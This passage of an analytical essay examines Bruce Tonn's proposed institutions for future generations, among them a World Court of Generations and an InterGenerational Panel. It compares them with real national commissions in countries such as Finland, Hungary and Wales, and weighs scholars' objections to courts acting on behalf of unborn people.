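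The panel's name closely resembles that of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which Tonn called "a global scale transformative initiative" in the title of a 2007 article. The climate panel's scientists assess published research, and governments approve the wording of its main summaries, but it cannot order anyone to cut emissions. If Tonn's panel worked the same way, it could report that a country was neglecting its duties, but it would need the court or public pressure to change anything. Descriptions of the system leave open who would choose the panel's members and whether governments would approve its findings.

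The World Court of Generations is more ambitious than most proposals for representing future people at the United Nations. Radavoi and Rayman-Bacchus (2023), in *Effective multilateralism for an intergenerational covenant*, describe several of these proposals. In 1986 a group of legal experts recommended an international ombudsman, and Malta later proposed a guardian who would warn governments about threats to future generations. In 2013 the UN Secretary-General proposed a High Commissioner who would do research and give advice but would not require reports from member states. Unlike a court, none of these officials would judge states.

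Radavoi and Rayman-Bacchus note that Tonn's proposal has not gained traction. They regard international law as an expression of what states have willed and agreed to. On their view, the court's powers would depend on the governments it was meant to restrain. The International Court of Justice already has this problem, because it can decide disputes only between states that have accepted its authority. It is unclear whether Tonn's court would have compulsory authority or only issue opinions, who its judges would be, who could bring a case, and what penalties it could impose.

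Chapter 8 of the 2021 book pairs "anticipatory institutions" with "perpetual organizations". If a duty binds every generation, someone in every generation has to carry it out, and a court that hears a single case cannot do that. The steward of a waste site would be a natural example of a perpetual organization, although Tonn evaluated designs for such stewards twenty years before the book.

### From a leak to a judgment

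A hypothetical waste site shows how the three bodies might work together. The site is one kilometer from a river that flows into a neighboring country. Contaminated groundwater is moving toward the river at two meters a year, so it will arrive in 500 years. An official with a ten-year horizon sees only 20 meters of movement. Tonn's summaries do not give a procedure for such a case, so the one below is an illustration based on the purposes of the three bodies.

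The local steward finds the contamination in a monitoring well and reports it to the national anticipatory institution, which estimates when it will reach the river and how many people may be living downstream. The institution would have to consider more than extinction risk, because one leaking site would not cause human extinction and would probably rank at the bottom of Tonn's six levels of action.

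To assess the problem, the InterGenerational Panel compares it with the perpetual obligations. The duties to reduce the risk of death and to inform people alive now clearly apply. The duty to maintain options makes the choice of remedy harder. Burying the waste deep underground and sealing it would protect people even if later generations forgot about it. Keeping it retrievable would let them use better technology, but the repository would have to stay open longer, and somebody would have to guard it. The panel could recommend sealing the waste after a fixed period, such as a century, unless a later review found a better method.

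The national government refuses to pay, so the downstream country asks the World Court of Generations to rule that the government has failed in its duties. The court might order a cleanup or only declare a breach and leave the government to choose a remedy.

If the government ignores the ruling, the court needs help from other states, perhaps through trade penalties or a shared cleanup fund. If the government complies, the steward still has to monitor the site for centuries and report again if the remedy fails.

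The case gets harder if the river never crosses a border. No other country would have much reason to complain, and the people at risk do not exist yet. The panel could bring the case itself, but it would then be both expert witness and prosecutor, and a government could reasonably question its neutrality. A separate guardian would avoid that conflict. The national institution could also sue, although few governments would keep funding an agency that took them to a world court.

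### The socio-cultural singularity

According to the description of Tonn's 2021 book, his "top-down" institutional reforms need support from "bottom-up" changes in people's psychology and culture. Tonn covers these changes in the chapter "Passing Through a Socio-Cultural Singularity".

Tonn's idea of a singularity goes back to his 2007 article. He credits the writer Vernor Vinge with the original notion, a future world dominated by super-intelligent computers. Other writers later used the word for any future that technology had changed beyond imagining. Tonn agrees that technology will play a part, but he mostly uses the word to mean an enormous change in how people think and behave. People would see themselves as serving Earth-life and would value sustainability over consumption. Cooperation would replace competition as the basis of politics and economics.

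The psychological part of this change is "universal belongingness", a feeling of connection with all past, present and future life. Tonn expects people who feel it to accept long-range duties more willingly. He also wants a "noosphere", the French priest Pierre Teilhard de Chardin's term for a sphere of shared human thought. It would begin with websites where tens of millions of people could discuss the planet's future, with help for people who lacked the technology or the language to take part.

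Tonn also expects people to produce more of their own energy, food and goods, so less money would change hands and gross national product would fall even if people lived better. Governments that depend on taxing wages and sales would then lose revenue. He recognizes that they would need another source of funds but does not identify one, even though his program might occupy a fifth of the workforce.

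He also wants more cultures, because he thinks a varied humanity can learn more and cope with more kinds of threat. He cites an estimate that about 10¹⁴³ variations of culture are possible. He argues that governments can design political systems but not cultures, which develop from the bottom up and need tolerance and freedom. This goal fits awkwardly with the noosphere, which he thinks will exist only when everyone on Earth shares values related to sustainability. People who reject those values would add to the diversity he wants but prevent the noosphere from forming. He could reduce this conflict by asking everyone to agree only on a few duties, such as preventing extinction.

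The 2007 article is also inconsistent about whether people can make the change. Tonn writes that no fundamental psychological barrier prevents them from accepting these responsibilities, but he also thinks they may need much longer lives first. If they do, his institutions may have to wait until medicine can extend lives. If belongingness is enough, they could start sooner, though it is unclear how a government would encourage a feeling that Tonn thinks has to develop from the bottom up. Several countries have set up institutions for future generations without waiting for either change, and Radavoi and Rayman-Bacchus observe that some of these institutions did not last long.

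## Would institutions like Tonn's work in practice?

No government has created a World Court of Generations, and Radavoi and Rayman-Bacchus attribute the lack of interest to how international law works. A court that judges governments on behalf of everyone not yet born fits the theory of international constitutionalism, which holds that law between states rests on values all humanity shares, much as a national constitution rests on the values of one people. Radavoi and Rayman-Bacchus instead favor legal positivism, which bases international law on states' agreement, and they argue that states mostly agree to what serves them.

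Radavoi and Rayman-Bacchus argue that loyalty is strongest toward close family and weakens as it extends to a community and then to humanity. They cite the response to Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, when Western governments helped but hesitated to send weapons, and China and India stayed silent. If states hold back when living people are desperate, they will probably do even less for foreigners born centuries from now. One war is weak evidence for such a general claim, and Radavoi and Rayman-Bacchus acknowledge that many international courts now have nearly compulsory jurisdiction. But living people usually press the cases in those courts.

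### National bodies or a global convention?

Radavoi and Rayman-Bacchus would start with individual countries and work up to a treaty. Their "intergenerational covenant" is modeled on human rights treaties, in which each state promises the others to respect the rights of its own people. Each member state would promise to respect the rights of its own future generations, as far as its resources allow. Officials from other member countries would review its record and help it improve. The covenant would have no sanctions at first, because they would deter governments worried about sovereignty. Later, an arbitration system might hear claims on behalf of one country's future generations against another country that kept ignoring the rules. This system would be close to Tonn's court, but governments would have had years to get used to milder scrutiny first.

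The philosopher Stephen Gardiner thinks national bodies are the wrong place to start. In *On the Scope of Institutions for Future Generations* (2022), he calls the underlying problem the "tyranny of the contemporary". In a simplified case, generations live one after another and care only about their own time. Each does something that brings it a modest benefit but imposes a severe burden on every later generation. These burdens add up, so the second generation carries one and the twentieth carries nineteen.

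Gardiner argues that reforms limited to one issue or one country leave most of this problem in place. If every parliament added a chamber for future generations, the chambers would have to coordinate to deal with a global threat and would end up sending delegates to a global forum. He would rather begin with the forum. The global constitutional convention he proposes would design permanent institutions and give separate representation to people living in different periods, over centuries and probably millennia. He considers a UN commissioner or envoy for future generations "woefully inadequate".

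A country that cares only about its own descendants still has a reason to prevent human extinction, but it also has a reason to let others pay. Suppose a program to prevent pandemics costs $10 billion and is worth $3 billion to each of ten countries. Its total value is $30 billion, but no country would fund it alone. So national bodies could all serve their own countries' descendants faithfully and still leave the program unfunded. Gardiner is right that the problem needs a global body, but his convention would also depend on governments taking part and accepting limits on their power, which he expects some to resist. The covenant requires less of governments and seems the more believable first step.

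### Promises in constitutions

Many countries have written future generations into their constitutions, although counts differ widely. According to an online summary of his 2021 book, Tonn analyzed 100 national constitutions and found specific provisions advocating for future generations in only two. Araujo and Koessler (2021), in *The Rise of the Constitutional Protection of Future Generations*, found explicit references in 81 of 196 constitutions, or 41 percent.

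Both figures can be right because they count different things. Araujo and Koessler included any explicit reference to future generations, even in a preamble. Kenya's preamble, for example, mentions sustaining the environment for future generations, which is enough to count but creates no enforceable duty by itself. Tonn's phrase suggests a much narrower test, perhaps covering only provisions that give future people an advocate. His choice of countries could also matter, but the narrower test is the more likely explanation. Since 115 constitutions don't mention future generations, a sample of 100 could miss all 81 that do, but a random sample would include about 41 of them.

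Other counts vary for similar reasons. *Sustainability and Constitutions* (Groppi, 2022) counts 67 constitutions that mention sustainability, mostly in general terms that legislators or judges would have to put into effect. JESC (2025) finds constitutional commitments to protect future generations in 15 of the 27 EU member states. *Institutional Innovations for Future Generations* (Averchenkova, Hickey and colleagues, 2026), a report for the democracy organization International IDEA, puts the worldwide share at more than half by 2021. It cites Araujo and Koessler, whose own figure is 41 percent.

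In Verfassungsblog's *The Rise of the Constitutional Protection of Future Generations* (2022), a shorter account of their research, Araujo and Koessler concluded that the practical effects of constitutional protections for future generations often lag behind the text, even in countries with strong provisions. Norway's Supreme Court held that the constitutional right to a healthy environment has legal force, but set a very high threshold for enforcing it. In Brazil, a Supreme Court judge told the government to produce a plan against deforestation within 60 days, but another judge's request for more time paused the ruling.

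Germany had the clearest success. In 2021 its constitutional court ruled parts of a climate law unconstitutional because the law did not specify how the country would cut emissions after 2030. The court relied on the rights of people already alive, whose freedom later in life was at risk, and used the constitution's reference to future generations to interpret those rights. This approach can work for dangers a few decades away. Tonn's courts would also cover dangers such as a leak that will reach a river in 500 years, which the German approach would not help with because nobody alive today will be drinking the water.

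### Why some national bodies lasted

*Representation of Future Generations in United Kingdom Policy-Making* (Jones, O'Brien and Ryan, 2024; first published in 2018) compared six bodies with very different powers.

| Country | Started | Main powers | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | 1993 | Research and advice by a parliamentary committee | Still operating; governments have tended to adopt its responses |
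| Israel | 2001 | Proposing bills and holding up others | Parliament appointed no successor after one five-year term |
| Scotland | 2005 | Research and public debate | Still operating; effect on policy hard to measure |
| Hungary | 2008 | Investigating complaints and taking legal action | A new government cut its powers and budget by 2012 |
| Singapore | 2009 | Research and training inside the prime minister's office | Still operating |
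| Wales | 2016 | Reviewing public bodies and making recommendations | Still operating |

Jones and colleagues conclude that politicians tend to reject bodies that receive too much power too early. Members of Israel's parliament complained that the commissioner had "too much authority to interfere in their work" and objected to the cost. Hungary's commissioner took on more than 200 substantive cases a year, often against the government or private companies. The right-wing Fidesz party then came to power, wrote a new constitution and merged the post into a general human rights office, which still has a weaker deputy for future generations.

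Finland's committee cannot block anything. Its 17 members come from all parties in proportion to their seats, and it had broad political and public support from the start. But limited powers alone do not protect an institution. Britain's Sustainable Development Commission only advised and criticized, and the government removed it easily in 2010 because it had no basis in statute. Politicians in Wales learned from this and established their commissioner by law.

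Jones and colleagues call this a dilemma because politicians quickly abolish strong bodies, while the weak ones they tolerate cannot make the changes that future people need. But six cases are too few to establish that strong bodies were abolished because of their power. Hungary's office also had cross-party support when it began. Singapore has had the same ruling party for half a century, so we can learn little from it about whether a body would survive a change of government. A body may also last a long time because it never inconveniences anyone.

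Wales offers the best hope of a middle course. Averchenkova and colleagues explain that a public body may reject the commissioner's recommendations if it publishes its reasons, although Jones and colleagues described the recommendations as binding. Despite this limited power, the commissioner helped stop a £1.4 billion motorway extension near Newport in 2019, arguing that it was incompatible with the law on future generations. The first minister confirmed that the law was instrumental in the decision. The first commissioner's budget peaked at just £1.8 million.

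An interviewee told Averchenkova and colleagues that the Welsh commissioner's effects took at least eight years to become measurable. Israel's office lasted five years and Hungary's original office about four, so neither had that long to show results. The Welsh evidence is also limited, because it comes partly from seven anonymous interviews with people who work on institutions for future generations and probably want them to succeed, and because nobody can fully separate the commissioner's influence from other causes.

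### After the UN declaration

In 2024 UN members adopted a Declaration on Future Generations, which Averchenkova and colleagues see as an opportunity for advocates. By June 2026, Jamaica and the Netherlands were leading a group of supportive states at the UN. A California county had endorsed the declaration and planned to appoint a local representative, and the European Union had a commissioner for intergenerational fairness. In Cameroon, commissions for future generations had spread to five traditional kingdoms with 60,000 to 80,000 people, though the commissions had no dedicated budgets.

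Spain's Balearic Islands had passed a law after a citizens' petition but had not yet set up the commission that the law required. Before the 2024 summit, the UN Secretary-General had said he would appoint an envoy for future generations, but Averchenkova and colleagues' non-exhaustive list of institutions does not include one. The list also does not include anything like a world court.

### How Tonn's designs compare

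Of Tonn's proposals, his national anticipatory institutions most resemble the bodies that have lasted. A national institution that studied long-term threats, reported to all parties and had a secure legal basis would combine the strengths of the Finnish and Welsh models. Its subject would still be unusual, since Jones and colleagues found that only one of the six bodies they studied had explicitly considered global catastrophic or existential risks. Existing bodies' success with roads and pollution is weak evidence that a similar office could persuade a government to spend heavily on preventing extinction.

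The InterGenerational Panel could also start small, perhaps by running the peer reviews that Radavoi and Rayman-Bacchus propose. The World Court has much worse prospects. If it could overrule governments from the start, it would provoke the same resentment as the Israeli and Hungarian offices did, and it would have no voters to defend it. It might do better by issuing advisory opinions that governments had to answer in public. A power to declare a "time of great peril" and put the future ahead of ordinary business would be even harder to defend, since it would interfere with almost everything politicians do.

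A constitutional amendment would protect the US Court of Generations from abolition, but the amendment would probably never win enough support from both parties to pass. Tonn's idea of making the House of Lords a guardian has been partly tried. In 2022 the Lords passed a bill to create a Future Generations Commission for the United Kingdom. The bill was still awaiting approval by the elected House of Commons when Radavoi and Rayman-Bacchus wrote in 2023.

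### Who can speak for future people?

Even a durable institution would face the objection that nobody knows what people in 2500 will want. González-Ricoy, in *Intergenerational Justice and Institutions for the Long Term*, suggests avoiding the problem by protecting basic needs instead of guessing at preferences. Ekeli's argument about bodily needs supports the same reply, since people will need clean water whatever else they value.

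A standard limited to basic needs may permit too much, though. Gardiner imagines a "squandering generation" that inherits a thriving society but cannot be bothered to maintain it. It leaves its successors poorer and in a more polluted world, but with just enough to get by. Most people would think it had behaved badly. It would also breach Tonn's twelve obligations, which include preserving knowledge, maintaining options and leaving sustainable societies. These duties require only slightly more guesswork than supplying clean water, because knowledge and options are useful to people with almost any goals. Guesswork is a much stronger objection to the duty to preserve the "essence" of the human species, because future people may disagree completely with a present-day court about what that is.

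The other major objection is that an unelected court could overrule living voters. Neither those voters nor future people could hold its judges accountable. González-Ricoy points out that independence from elections does not make officials care about the future, and that central bankers and judges seem no less partisan than ordinary citizens. Judges might also use the interests of the unborn as an excuse to neglect people alive now.

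González-Ricoy replies that existing governments need justification too, because they make decisions for future people who have no vote. A doctor may treat an unconscious patient without consent if the treatment serves the patient's interests, and an institution might represent future people on similar grounds. A narrow mandate and close monitoring would reduce the risk of abuse. But if elected politicians do the monitoring, they bring back the short-term pressures the institution was meant to avoid.

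Gardiner adds that the living can always overturn an institution that treats them unfairly, while people in 2400 cannot refreeze an ice sheet. The Israeli and Hungarian cases support his point that such bodies are easy to overturn, but his reply is weaker for Tonn's American court, which a simple majority could not abolish. *Between a Rock and a Hard Place*, an article on constitutional theory, describes the wider problem that constitution-makers bind later generations to their own political choices. Americans in 2126 would be among the future people the court was meant to protect, but they would have to live with a court they had not chosen.

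Jörg Tremmel would reduce the conflict with voters by giving a representative of the future the right to initiate laws rather than block them. His model, the subject of a 2021 chapter listed in the University of Tübingen's *Research contributions*, adds a fourth branch to government. A right of initiative would force legislators to consider a proposal but leave the decision to them. It also suits 500-year problems caused by neglect, where there is no new law to block. It would be much less useful against a laboratory about to run a dangerous experiment, because legislators might not act in time. The historical evidence does not show which right works better, since Israel's commissioner could both propose bills and delay them.

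### Would the public support them?

Tonn has some evidence that many people take extinction seriously. *Beliefs about human extinction* (Tonn, 2009) reported a web survey in which 45 percent of almost 600 respondents believed humans would become extinct. Many thought it could happen within 500 to 1,000 years, while others put it 5,000 or more years away. Older people and those who thought more about the future were more likely to expect extinction, and secular respondents were more likely to expect it than Protestants.

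These results are weak evidence about support for Tonn's institutions. A web survey does not necessarily represent the public, and someone can expect humanity to die out eventually without wanting a court to prevent it. Respondents who believed humans have little control over their future were also more likely to expect extinction, and they may see the least point in trying to prevent it.

Averchenkova and colleagues cite a 2024 survey by Fairbrother that found support above 75 percent for institutions for future generations across six countries, including the United States, India and Nigeria. However, people can approve of an institution in a survey without giving anything up. González-Ricoy describes experiments by Jacobs and Matthews in which handing a policy to an independent body did not increase people's support for long-term investments. Jacobs and Matthews think people hesitate because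 they do not know what motivates the officials.

Tonn's ideas can also spread without a new institution. A planner could use the twelve obligations as a checklist without waiting for a government to create a court. In the 2025 workshop talk on natural hazards, Stiefel paired the obligations with two other guardrails: using several methods of foresight and watching for unintended consequences. Stiefel is Tonn's co-author, so the talk is not evidence that others have taken up the ideas independently.
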